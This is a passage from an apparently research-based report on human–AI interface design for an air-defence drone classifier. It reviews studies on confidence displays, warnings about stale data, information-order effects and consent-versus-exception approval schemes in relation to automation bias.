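Spain and Bliss also told some students that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete. With poor images and 75% confidence, the first group reported 20.3 targets on average and the second 17.8. With good images, the description made no significant difference. People seem to rely more on a system's reputation when they can't see well themselves. This is worrying because the conditions that limit their view, such as fog, may also make the system less reliable.

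### No agreement in recent studies

More recent papers haven't settled whether scores help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help and found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. How much the confidence mattered depended on the quality of the AI's explanation. The paper also cites a medical study by Tschandl and colleagues in which support tools improved doctors' diagnoses more when the tools included confidence scores.

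One reason for the disagreement may be that people judge a system by its record. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin on predicting the outcome of speed dates. The effect of the AI's confidence depended on how accurate people believed the AI to be. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), which also describes Rechkemmer and Yin's work, reports that accuracy people had seen for themselves influenced their acceptance more than stated confidence did. An operator who has watched the system label drones correctly through a month of clear weather might therefore give too little weight to a low confidence score on the first foggy day.

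*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* reports that when an AI expressed general doubt through hedged wording, people became less confident and less likely to accept its answers, but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

Uncertainty displays may also make operators less confident in their own decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants who planned nurses' shifts with a forecast were less sure of their decisions when the forecast included its uncertainty (p = .011). Adding the forecast's past performance did not significantly restore their confidence. Their confidence was also unrelated to how well they did the task, so asking operators how they feel about a display can't replace measuring their decisions.

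### Describing the situation or recommending an action

A status display shows the operator what is happening, and a command display shows the operator what to do. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared the two with 27 pilots in simulated icing encounters. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 approaches.

Both status and command displays helped pilots handle icing when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those without any aid. Wrong information hurt performance particularly with command displays and with types of icing that the pilots didn't know. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

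At the air base, "Drone" is a status and "Alert the crew" is a command. The three-screen interface fits this recommendation because it begins with the status of the sensors and of the object. But if pressing "Authorise" always alerts the crew, and the operator has no other available response to "Drone", the label works much like a command with an extra step, and the operator gains little from seeing a status instead.

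The notices can also do harm if they are wrong, as this experiment's status display did when the aid's assessment of the icing was wrong. If a faulty monitor reports "Radar: jamming", the operator may disregard the only working sensor. The sample was small, with nine pilots per group, but they were professionals doing a realistic version of their job, unlike the participants in most of the later experiments.

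### Telling people that the data are old

The closest test of the notice "Last measured position: 40 seconds old" comes from Canada's defence research agency. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), volunteers played an infantry soldier guarding a checkpoint in a computer simulation. Figures appeared one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot enemies and spare friends. They could tell the two apart by their weapons, uniforms and walk, and by whether they were aiming a rifle.

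In the first experiment, 24 players tried two devices. One was a light on the rifle that turned blue if the figure the player queried was a friend. The other was a hand-held map that marked friendly soldiers with blue dots. With either device, players shot more enemies and fewer friends than they did unaided.

The second experiment, also with 24 people, kept only the map. Players started with live positions. In the second block, the positions were 10 seconds old, but nobody told the players. In the third, the researchers told them about the same delay. In the last block, the positions were live again.

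Players hit more than 90% of the enemies in every block. But they shot significantly more friends when the map lagged than when it showed live positions. Knowing about the lag made no detectable difference (p = .822).

This result raises doubts about the design because players who knew that the map was out of date could have relied more on the uniforms and weapons visible on the screen. Either the players didn't do this or it didn't help enough. They also became more willing to shoot in general.

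One possible explanation is that players misread the empty parts of the map. A soldier walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres in 10 seconds, so a friend could appear where the map showed nobody. The warning gave the age of the data, but players still had to work out, while a figure was walking past, that an empty spot no longer meant "not a friend". A 15-metre circle around each dot would have shown them where that friend could be, though Bryant and Smith didn't test one.

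The result is tentative for several reasons. All players did the unwarned block first, so by the time they were warned they may already have noticed the lag or settled into a way of playing. The instructions also stressed urgency, telling players that the enemies were about to attack an orphanage. And an experiment this small could easily miss a modest benefit.

The census experiment by Zhang and colleagues also tested whether telling people about a gap in the model's data changes how much they rely on it. They told half the participants that the model didn't consider marital status, the most important input, and marked that line of the table as "extra information for you". These participants' reliance on the model did not differ significantly from that of the others (p = .792).

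It was reasonable not to change course in that case, since the model was right 83% of the time in testing without marital status and 84% with it. But the participants could hardly have known this, because the notice listed the missing information without giving its effect on accuracy. An operator who reads "Camera: lens fogged" also can't tell how much the fault matters. In the worked example, fog and jamming together cut the share of correct flags from 92% to 57%, while another fault might cut it by a single point. So it seems sensible for a notice to give the likely effect of a fault wherever engineers have measured it.

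### When two displays disagree

Sometimes the only sign of a fault is that two sources contradict each other. Bliss, Fallon and colleagues (2005) studied this with 15 pilot-copilot teams in a simulated flight in *Reactions of Air Transport Flight Crews to Displays of Weather*. The crews had weather images from both the aircraft's radar and NEXRAD, a network of weather radars on the ground. The images sometimes conflicted, and the crews had to decide whether to fly around the weather.

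Crews often took the detour. When the onboard radar and the ground picture disagreed, crews trusted the radar more but still used the ground picture to improve their understanding of the situation. They were less aware of the situation and had a higher workload when the weather was farther away.

Their caution is harder to copy at an air base, where no option is as safe as a detour. Even holding the track for more data uses time the operator may not have.

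Bliss and colleagues also point out that a combined weather picture can mix information that is a minute or two old with information that is much older, and pilots may wrongly assume that all of it is equally recent. The airspace interface should therefore show the age of each sensor's data separately, because a single time stamp on a fused picture could hide the fact that one source has stopped updating.

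### Making sure that people see it

Uncertainty information can help operators only if they look at it. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) tested two ways of showing the uncertainty of AI-identified targets on a military map: a permanent label showing the probabilities, and a dot that revealed them when users moved the pointer over it. Users understood the situation better with the permanent label, which also ensured that they read all the probabilities, though the sample was small.

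By contrast, Marusich and colleagues found in their second experiment that accuracy was about the same with all four formats they tested. They gave each of 600 people one graphic, which showed either a single estimate or a range, drawn with either a needle or dots. The two results are compatible, because all four graphics were in plain view, whereas users of the military map could miss the numbers behind a dot. The style of a graphic may matter much less than whether people have to look for it.

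The three-screen interface does well on this point because operators must go through the notices to reach the label, although they might not read them.

### Explaining the answer

Much of the research on "why" explains why the AI chose its answer, for instance by listing the inputs that counted most, whereas the first screen covers what might be wrong with those inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by showing nine more people a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the model's income prediction. Unlike the confidence score, the chart didn't lead people to rely on the model more when it was more likely to be right.

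Explanations of this kind can raise accuracy and still make people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with some knowledge of AI, though not drone operators, reviewed alerts about cyberattacks on drones. Some saw only the AI's verdict, some also had a dashboard of charts that explained it, and some could question a chatbot that drew on the same explanations. Everyone made an initial and then a final decision on the same 20 alerts, of which the AI got 14 right and six wrong.

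| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final decisions that were right | 62% | 74% | 71% |

The last line shows that people using either interface did better than the verdict-only group, but most of that improvement could have come from agreeing with the AI more often. The AI was right 70% of the time, so a person who accepted every verdict would have been too. The chatbot group was right 71% of the time, and the dashboard group did only a little better.

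The third line matters most for an approval step. People who had spotted a mistake by the AI gave up their correct answer in most cases after using either interface, and in about nine out of ten cases after using the chatbot. This was hardly visible in their own trust ratings, which averaged 4.23 for the chatbot and 4.20 for the dashboard.

The difference between the chatbot and the dashboard is less certain than it looks in the table. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the three groups differed overall but didn't compare them in pairs, and the third line is based on at most six alerts per person. They also chose alerts for which the AI's confidence didn't indicate whether it was right, so participants couldn't use a score to decide when to doubt it.

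Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a fluent answer makes uncertainty harder to notice unless the interface shows it explicitly. If they are right, a blunt notice such as "Camera: lens fogged" should work better than a friendly paragraph about the object's wings. They didn't test such a notice, so their experiment can't show that one would have helped.

### A named cause against a number alone

At least one experiment has compared showing a confidence score alone with showing the score and the reasons for the uncertainty. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 online workers use an AI system to check factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. The system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could use this verdict or do more research, much as the airspace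 operator can authorise a label or hold the track. They could also click to open the two documents behind the verdict.

One group saw only the verdict and the percentage. Another also saw what had raised or lowered the AI's certainty, such as a passage in one document that contradicted the claim. A third group saw reasons for the verdict itself.

| | Score only | Score and reasons for the uncertainty | Score and reasons for the verdict |
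| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 71.4% | 76.1% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 32.1% | 39.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 55% | 57% |
| Found the explanations helpful (out of 5) | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

People who saw the reasons for the uncertainty accepted slightly fewer wrong AI verdicts than people who saw the score alone. But the three groups didn't differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdict (p = .164), and seeing the reasons didn't make people significantly better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The sample was sized to detect a medium effect, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

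The percentage clearly affected whether people used the AI's verdicts, even though Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims in this experiment so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty. People used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. Naming the reasons for the uncertainty didn't significantly weaken that effect.

Participants' comments suggest why showing the reasons for the AI's uncertainty had so little effect. Nearly everyone who wrote about the score-only version mentioned checking the documents, which probably made up for the missing explanation. Some people found the reasons confusing, because one passage could raise the AI's certainty while the next lowered it. Others used them to decide when to trust the system less. A sensor notice such as "Lens fogged" might work better, because it is much easier to understand than a list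 of conflicting passages.

People who saw reasons opened all the evidence much less often than people who saw only a number, which is the more troubling result for the airspace design. This did no measurable harm in the fact-checking task, perhaps because the reasons quoted some of the evidence. But a notice about a fogged lens contains no evidence about the object in the sky. If it gives operators the same feeling of having already checked, they may authorise the label without calling the lookout.

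## Does it matter whether the uncertainty or the score comes first?

In the fact-checking experiment, people saw the reasons for the AI's uncertainty alongside its percentage, and the percentage still influenced them. The airspace interface instead shows the notices on a separate screen before the score. There are reasonable psychological arguments for and against this order. No published experiment appears to have compared the two orders using real fault notices and confidence scores, so the evidence has to come from related research on estimates, medical diagnosis and air defence.

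### The case for showing the uncertainty first

Anchoring is people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have just seen. The classic explanation is that they start from the number and adjust too little. An operator who sees "Drone, 0.92" and then reads about the fog and the jamming might lower their estimate to 0.8, even though only 57% of such labels are right. If the notices come first, the operator can think about the fog and the jamming without a number to start from.

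*Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested the timing of an anchor in a preregistered study with 312 online participants. The study measured how far people's estimates moved from the anchor towards the true value, where 0 means they repeated the anchor and 1 means they reached the true value. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came before the information about the target and 0.68 when it came after. With a true value of 100 and an anchor of 20, that would mean estimates of about 61 and 74.

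This supports showing the score late, though the size of the effect is unclear. The paper reports 0.52 standard deviations, but its averages and spreads imply about 0.8. Estimates also fell well short of the true value when the anchor came last, so moving a score to the end probably weakens its influence without removing it. The task was also different, because participants had to produce a number, whereas an operator has to authorise a label, reject it or wait.

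The evidence that anchoring happens is stronger than the evidence for why it happens. One explanation is that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too early. If so, people with less time should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this prediction in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, using four studies with 898 people, and could not confirm it. In two of the studies, the anchoring effect itself did not appear. So we can't assume that a longer pause after the score would let operators correct for it. Another explanation is that a number brings to mind reasons why it might be right, so an operator who has read "Drone, 0.92" sees rotors in a blurry picture. That would also be a reason to hold the score back.

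### Why the last item may count most

The opposite prediction comes from the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. It describes how people revise a belief as evidence arrives piece by piece. White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020), in *The cost of asking*, set out its equations. In the version for weighing evidence for and against a claim, with belief *S* and the strength of the evidence *s* both between 0 and 1, the simplest form of the rule is:

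- Evidence against the claim lowers belief by *S* × *s*.
- Evidence for the claim raises belief by (1 − *S*) × *s*.

A strong belief can therefore fall further than a weak one, which has more room to rise. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) describe this as a contrast or surprise effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

Suppose an operator is undecided about whether a track is a drone, so their belief starts at 0.5. The score is evidence of strength 0.8 that the track is a drone, and the operator takes the warning as evidence of strength 0.6 that it is not.

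| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score, then warning | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.90 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| Warning, then score | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.8 = 0.84 |

Given the same two pieces of information, one operator ends up leaning towards "bird" and the other is fairly sure of "drone". Psychologists call this a recency effect, because the latest item has the most influence. When the first item has the most influence, they call it a primacy effect.

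The gap between the two orders always equals the product of the strengths of the score and the warning, here 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, whatever the operator believed at the start. A bigger problem for the interface is that belief can't end below 0.8 if the score comes last, however strong the warning was. Even if the warning took belief down to 0, the score would then raise it by 1 × 0.8.

White and colleagues also describe an averaging version of the model, which Hogarth and Einhorn intended for estimates. In this version, each item moves belief towards its own value. Suppose belief starts at 0.5, the score points to 0.9 and the warning points to 0.2. Belief ends at 0.35 if the warning comes last and at 0.71 if the score does, so the later item still has more influence. Under the first rule, the order of several warnings doesn't matter, because each one multiplies belief by (1 − *s*). It does matter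 in the averaging version. If belief again starts at 0.5, a warning that points to 0.2 followed by one that points to 0.4 leaves it at 0.38, and the reverse order leaves it at 0.34.

### How large the effect is in practice

Some good evidence supports the model. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency effects when pieces of evidence conflicted, and larger effects when the pieces were further apart, as the model predicts. The effect was still significant after training meant to help people understand the task.

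A study of 315 physicians by Bergus and colleagues, reported in *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (Trueblood and Busemeyer, 2012), gives an idea of the size of the order effect. The physicians estimated the probability that a woman had an infection, starting at 0.67 on average. Those who read her history and examination findings first raised their estimate to 0.78, then lowered it to 0.51 after reading the laboratory results. Those who read the laboratory results first lowered their estimate to 0.44, then raised it to 0.59 after reading the history and examination findings.

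The final gap was 0.08 (p = .03), one sixth of the gap in the worked example. Much of the difference arises because the example uses invented, high strengths of 0.8 and 0.6. The physicians' figures fit the rule for negative evidence very well, since the laboratory results cut the estimate by about 35% of its current value in one order and 34% in the other. The history closed 33% of the distance to 1 when it came first but only 27% when it came last. With strengths of about a third, the model predicts a gap of about 0.11, slightly larger than the physicians showed. An effect of this size would matter most for tracks where the operator is already close to the line between authorising and holding.

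The model also distinguishes between people who judge after each item and people who judge once at the end. According to White and colleagues, Hogarth and Einhorn associated recency with step-by-step judgement and thought that a single final judgement could produce primacy. That seems to favour the airspace interface, where people make one decision after everything has appeared on screen.

But *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996) found a recency effect even when physicians gave only a single estimate at the end. Family physicians read about a patient with a brief neurological disturbance and a normal brain scan, then judged whether the cause was a temporary loss of blood supply or a tumour. They thought a loss of blood supply was less likely when the patient's history of lung cancer came at the end of the case instead of the beginning. More experienced physicians showed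 the effect too. Operators may likewise update their beliefs as they read, even if the interface doesn't ask them to.

### A jammed radar is not evidence of a bird

The worked example is seriously limited because it treats the warning as evidence against "drone", as a normal laboratory result is evidence against an infection. A fogged lens is about as likely with a drone overhead as with a gull, so it doesn't help the operator tell which one is there. The warning should only reduce the weight the operator gives to the score. Jamming might even be evidence for a drone, because someone who sends one has a reason to jam the radar.

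For a correct reasoner, the order makes no difference. In the airspace example, one track in five is a drone. Leaving aside what jamming may reveal about an enemy's plans, an operator who reads the notices first should still put the chance of a drone at 0.2. The label then raises it to 0.57, because "drone" labels are right that often when these faults are present. An operator who sees the label first might go up to 0.92, the figure for clear conditions, and then down to 0.57 after reading the notices. As Trueblood and Busemeyer point out, ordinary probability theory requires the final estimate to be the same in either order, so order effects are hard to explain as correct reasoning.

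Whether a later score will undo an earlier warning depends on how operators interpret the warning. If "Radar: jamming" makes them think "probably not a drone", the belief-adjustment model applies, and the warning has less influence because it comes first. If they take it as a comment on the upcoming score, seeing it first may help, since they can discount the score when they see it instead of revising a view they have already formed. They could also forget the warning by the next screen.

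The medical experiments can't settle whether the order matters here, because a history of cancer is itself evidence about the diagnosis. A suitable test would give operators the same notices and scores in both orders and count how many right and wrong labels they authorise. It would also need some tracks where the fault hardly affects accuracy, to identify operators who become cautious about everything.

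Trueblood and Busemeyer's explanation of order effects suggests another difficulty. They propose that people consider different kinds of information from different points of view and can't easily take two of them at once. A physician knows how to read a patient's history and a laboratory result, but not what every combination of the two implies. Similarly, an operator may know a lot about radar faults and how drones fly, but not know how often the classifier is right about a drone-like track in fog.

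### Patriot officers

The experiments most similar to the air base case used officers who operate the Patriot, a US Army air-defence missile system. *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1995) describes one run on Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, officers who received the same information in a different order made different identification judgements and took different engagement actions. This is stronger evidence than a shift in a stated probability, because the order changed what trained people did with a simulated weapon. Adelman and Bresnick next wanted to find out whether changing the display could remove the bias.

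The work belongs to a line of research on the belief-adjustment model that includes Adelman, Tolcott and Bresnick's *Examining the Effect of Information Order on Expert Judgment* (1993). *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, a chapter on these experiments by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, describes the model's prediction that the same piece of contrary evidence has more impact when a person's current belief is stronger.

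Adelman sums up the Patriot research in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing of Patriot Air Defense Officers* by saying that experienced officers reinterpret the same information when its order changes. Their first impression persists (primacy) if they can explain away the latest item; otherwise, the latest item outweighs it. The research supported this for both individuals and two-person teams, so adding a colleague who sees the same screens in the same order may not help.

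This is the best argument for the design. An operator who has just read "Camera: lens fogged" can explain away a score of 0.92 because it came from a fogged camera. An operator who has already accepted "Drone, 0.92" can instead explain away the fault notice, perhaps by assuming that the radar detected the object anyway. On Adelman's account, both operators would keep their first impression, so the interface should raise doubt first.

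It wouldn't work if the operator believed the score already allowed for the fog, because there would be nothing left to explain away. The interface's explanation of the score may therefore matter as much as the score's position.

### When the person judges before the AI

Better evidence exists on the related question of whether people should form their own view before they see the AI's. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight had to enter a provisional diagnosis before seeing the output and could then revise it. The output showed a confidence score for each finding, with a red triangle flagging any score of at least 60%.

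| | AI output at once | Own diagnosis first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The "clearer" findings are the ones the researchers expected radiologists to disagree about least. Overall agreement was high in both groups largely because most findings were absent from most X-rays, so the second line better measures the AI's influence.

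The radiologists who judged first were 4 points more accurate when the AI was wrong and 2 points less accurate when it was right. At those rates, judging first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. In the airspace example, 8% of "drone" labels are wrong in clear air and 43% in fog with jamming. Taken at face value, these figures imply that operators should judge first in fog with jamming but not in clear air. But the radiologist figures are too uncertain to base a rule on, because accuracy with a wrong AI has a standard error of 4 points in the smaller group.

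Fog also complicates the choice of order because the operator sees badly too. *When Should AI Follow?* (2025) used a simulation to compare a human who starts a task and hands it to an AI with the reverse. Starting with the human was clearly better when the human performed well, and the advantage grew with the quality of the human's work. An operator who can see very little in fog may have no first judgement worth protecting.

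Radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 assessments after seeing the AI's output, about 5% of the cases in which they had disagreed with it. The AI's output came last but had almost no influence, which is the opposite of a recency effect. This is probably because the radiologists had committed to an answer, whereas the physicians in the infection study gave estimates that they expected to update.

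In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, rated their confidence and then saw the AI's answer. The more confident they were in their own answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's (an odds ratio of 0.58), even after the analysis allowed for whether each answer was correct. That odds ratio would lower a 50% chance of adopting the AI's answer to 37%. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment, so it needs confirmation.

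Other studies of who goes first, the person or the AI, have had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite work by Green and Chen, who found that making a provisional prediction slightly improved people's overall performance, and by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that it reduced reliance on wrong advice. An earlier experiment by Fogliato found no difference. Most participants in these studies were lay people.

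In the X-ray study, the red triangle flag influenced radiologists more than the score did. Among those who saw the AI's output immediately, 20% reported findings that the AI scored just under 60%, and 48% reported those scored just over it, although the scores were only a few points apart. Among those who made their own judgment before seeing the output, the jump was smaller, from 25% to 40%. Some rise is natural as confidence increases, but the flag seems to have caused much of it. An airspace screen that hid the 0.92 but showed the word "Drone" would therefore still display a strong anchor.

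Second, the order hardly mattered for findings that the lead radiologist had classed as critical. Radiologists reported 67% of flagged critical findings when they saw the output at once and 65% when they judged first. For other flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Perhaps people look harder when the stakes are high. If so, the order might also matter less for high-stakes decisions at an air base. But the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence.

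### Alternatives to a fixed order

Putting the notices and the score on one screen may reduce the order effect but is unlikely to remove it, because people still read one before the other. In the belief-adjustment model, a person who takes in both before updating changes their belief only once. If the operator in the worked example averages a strength of +0.8 and one of −0.6, the combined evidence is +0.1 and belief ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, between the two extremes. However, the physicians who judged once at the end still showed recency, and people will usually read a large "0.92" before the three lines of small print beside it. A shared screen also makes the notices easier to skip.

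Another possibility is to withhold the score until the operator has read the notices. The airspace interface does this only weakly, because an operator can open the next screen without reading the last one. A designer could check by asking the operator to rate how serious the faults are, but doing so might affect how the operator sees the score. In four experiments by White and colleagues with workplace surveys, involving 868 people, rating one item made people's ratings of a contrasting next item more extreme. If the same thing happened here, an operator who had just rated the faults as serious might find a score of 0.92 more impressive than an operator who had only read about them. Staff surveys are very different from air-defence screens, but it would be easy to test whether the effect occurs there too.

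Asking for a decision would probably be better than asking for a rating. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes an AI-assisted workflow for social science in which researchers must approve each step before they can see the estimates it leads to, so they can't adjust their standards to suit the result. At the air base, the operator could decide before seeing the label whether the data are good enough to act on or whether to call the lookout first. This commits the operator to a judgement about the sensors, which the notices can inform, rather than a guess about a blurry object. The paper didn't measure how long its reviewers spent at each step or what they looked at, so the case for this arrangement rests on the logic of committing in advance.

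The third alternative is to show a score that engineers have already lowered to account for the fault, such as 0.57 for fog and jamming. Order then matters much less, because the operator no longer has to combine a number with a warning, and 0.57 is the right number to anchor on. The warning can go beside the score or after it.

Nobody can correct the score for an unmeasured fault. Whether the notice comes before or after the score, the operator has to discount 0.92 by an unknown amount, and if it comes after, the number has already made an impression. Withholding the score avoids both problems, though the label might still act as an anchor, as the red triangles did for the radiologists.

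## Does requiring an operator's consent get the machine's errors caught?

Whatever order the screens come in, they end with an approval step. Requiring this approval is called management by consent. The main alternative, management by exception, replaces the "Authorise" button with a countdown and a "Stop" button.

Under consent, the operator must act on every "drone" label, including the correct ones. Under exception, the operator needs to act only on the wrong ones, but has to find them before the countdown ends. An operator who decides that a track is a bird can prevent the shot under either arrangement, but if the operator does nothing, the shot goes ahead only under exception.

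### When nobody looks at a track

On the foggy morning in the earlier example, the system flagged 280 tracks as drones, and 160 of them were. Suppose the operator is too busy to look at a quarter of the flags, about 40 drones and 30 birds. Under consent, the crew hears about none of these 70 tracks, so 40 drones fly on. Under exception, the crew goes after all 70 and fires at 30 birds.

Requiring consent is the better default here if firing at a bird does more than 1.33 times (40/30) as much harm as letting a drone through. In clear air, the system flags 190 drones and 16 birds, so the threshold rises to about 12 (190/16), because a larger share of the flags that lapse without consent are real drones.

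This is a decent argument for requiring consent when sensors are failing, because ignored flags are then more likely to be wrong. But it applies only when the operator does nothing. An operator who presses "Authorise" without noticing a mistake gets the same result as one who ignores a countdown. The value of consent therefore also depends on whether operators notice mistakes before approving them, and the best evidence on that comes from airline pilots.

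### Pilots want to be asked

In Olson and Sarter's survey, *Automation Management Strategies* (2000), 206 airline pilots strongly preferred management by consent to management by exception and to full automation. They most often cited control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task wasn't critical.

These answers don't settle what to do at an air base, where the decision is highly critical but the operator may be busy and short of time. They also show only what pilots like. In the same survey, 78.2% said that automation had surprised them, and many found it too easy to override, too difficult to override, or both. Pilots who don't always know what the automation will do may have trouble judging what they are consenting to.

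### Thirty pilots and eight hidden conflicts

*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested this question directly. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to a series of clearances (instructions from air traffic control about where and how high to fly). Each descent contained a different conflict, caused either by the clearance itself or by the automation carrying it out inappropriately.

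Olson and Sarter's *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999) uses the term "goal conflict" for a problem in the clearance, such as an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. An implementation conflict arises when the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the task in an unexpected way.

Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, so they let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected.

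Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of automation doing too much. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, which requires a new descent plan. But if controllers have only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, they still expect it to meet the old restrictions. The pilot, who asked only for a runway change, often doesn't notice that the restrictions are gone.

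Olson and Sarter concluded that pilots missed the conflicts because they had difficulty predicting what the automation would do and received poor feedback from it.

These causes make each other worse. According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits have largely stopped scanning all their instruments and instead check particular readings to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. This check should reveal when the automation does less than expected, but if it does everything they expect plus something extra, the check succeeds and they have no reason to look further. Only a conspicuous signal could then draw their attention to the extra action.

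Pilots can miss an error even when the information they need to catch it is available in the cockpit. In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with that information still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), found that pilots detected conflicts less well when they had high trust in air traffic control, perhaps because they assumed the controller's instructions had already been checked. More surprisingly, pilots also detected conflicts poorly when they had low trust in the automation. Distrust alone may not help, because a pilot who expects problems still has to know where to look for them.

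The same problem could easily occur at the air base. Suppose authorising the label "drone" also switches on a jammer, which cuts the link to the base's own surveillance drone. The operator has judged the label correctly and checked that the crew got the alert. Unless the approval screen lists the effect on the surveillance drone, the operator has also unknowingly consented to losing contact with it.

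### Which mistakes people catch

Some mistakes are much easier to catch than others. In *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness* (Hahn and Hansman, 1992), nine airline pilots received faulty clearances mixed in with acceptable ones. They caught 96% of the 83 clearances that would have taken them into a storm, but only 55% of 52 routing errors, such as a route to the wrong destination.

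The storms were easier to recognize as problems for two reasons. They appeared on the same display as the route, so a pilot could see the two cross. Also, a storm in the way is always a problem, whereas a changed route is normal and may be due to traffic the pilot doesn't know about. A bird labelled "drone" is probably more like a routing error, because the label looks much the same whether it is right or wrong.

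Hahn and Hansman also varied how the clearance arrived. It came by voice, as text, or as a drawing on the cockpit displays.

| | Drawn | Text | Voice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caught any faulty clearance | 91% | 78% | 76% |
| Caught a storm error immediately | 100% | 52% | 56% |

The advantage of the drawing in the second line was statistically significant, but the differences in the first line weren't. With text or voice, pilots eventually caught nearly all the storm errors, but often only after they had accepted the clearance, read it back or entered it into the flight computer.

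The second line matters more for an approval step. A pilot who accepts a route and notices a storm a minute later can usually ask for another one, but an operator who notices flapping wings a minute after pressing "Authorise" may be too late.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether automatic entry of the clearance helps. In Hahn and Hansman's study, pilots caught 64% of routing errors when the computer entered the clearance and 42% when they typed it themselves. Pilots said automatic entry gave them more time to think about the route. But there were too few errors to confirm the difference, and the simulator's keypad differed from the one the pilots normally used.

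However, Olson describes a 1999 simulator study in which automatic entry made pilots less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them, because they were less aware of their current altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some started looking for a fault in the autopilot.

Both results could be right. A pilot who doesn't have to type has more attention for the overall route but is less aware of details such as the current altitude. Olson concludes that automation can help or hurt, depending on how much work it saves and how much it reduces awareness. An operator who no longer labels tracks by hand might likewise have more time to think about what a drone is doing near the base, but be worse at noticing that its last measured position is 40 seconds old.

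### Consent and exception with several drones

Few experiments have compared consent and exception directly. In one, published by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper in 2002, people supervised up to four simulated drones. According to Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, consent produced better performance and situation awareness than either manual control or exception. A 2004 follow-up by Ruff and other colleagues found no such difference.

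Cummings and Mitchell then tested twelve people, most of them students or military personnel, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. They were split into four groups of three, and each group had a different level of support, from a plain table of times to full management by exception. Under management by exception, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action. A box gave the operator up to 30 seconds' warning of each action.

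During the mission, messages in a chat window sometimes removed a target from the list. An operator who missed or forgot the message could destroy something that was no longer a target. This happened seven times in the busier sessions and once in the quieter ones, a significant difference.

People at the exception level destroyed more wrong targets than people at the two middle levels, even though they scored highest on questions about what was currently happening. Cummings and Mitchell saw this as possible automation bias, which Cummings had already reported in other time-critical command systems. They suggested that operators were content to let the computer fire and didn't compare its actions with the updated list.

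This is weak evidence against exception. Each level had only three people, and the difference between levels wasn't statistically significant. The manual group, who couldn't leave the firing to a computer, also destroyed more wrong targets than the middle groups. Having to fire by hand didn't make them check the list. Busy people missed the messages under both arrangements, and there were eight errors in total.

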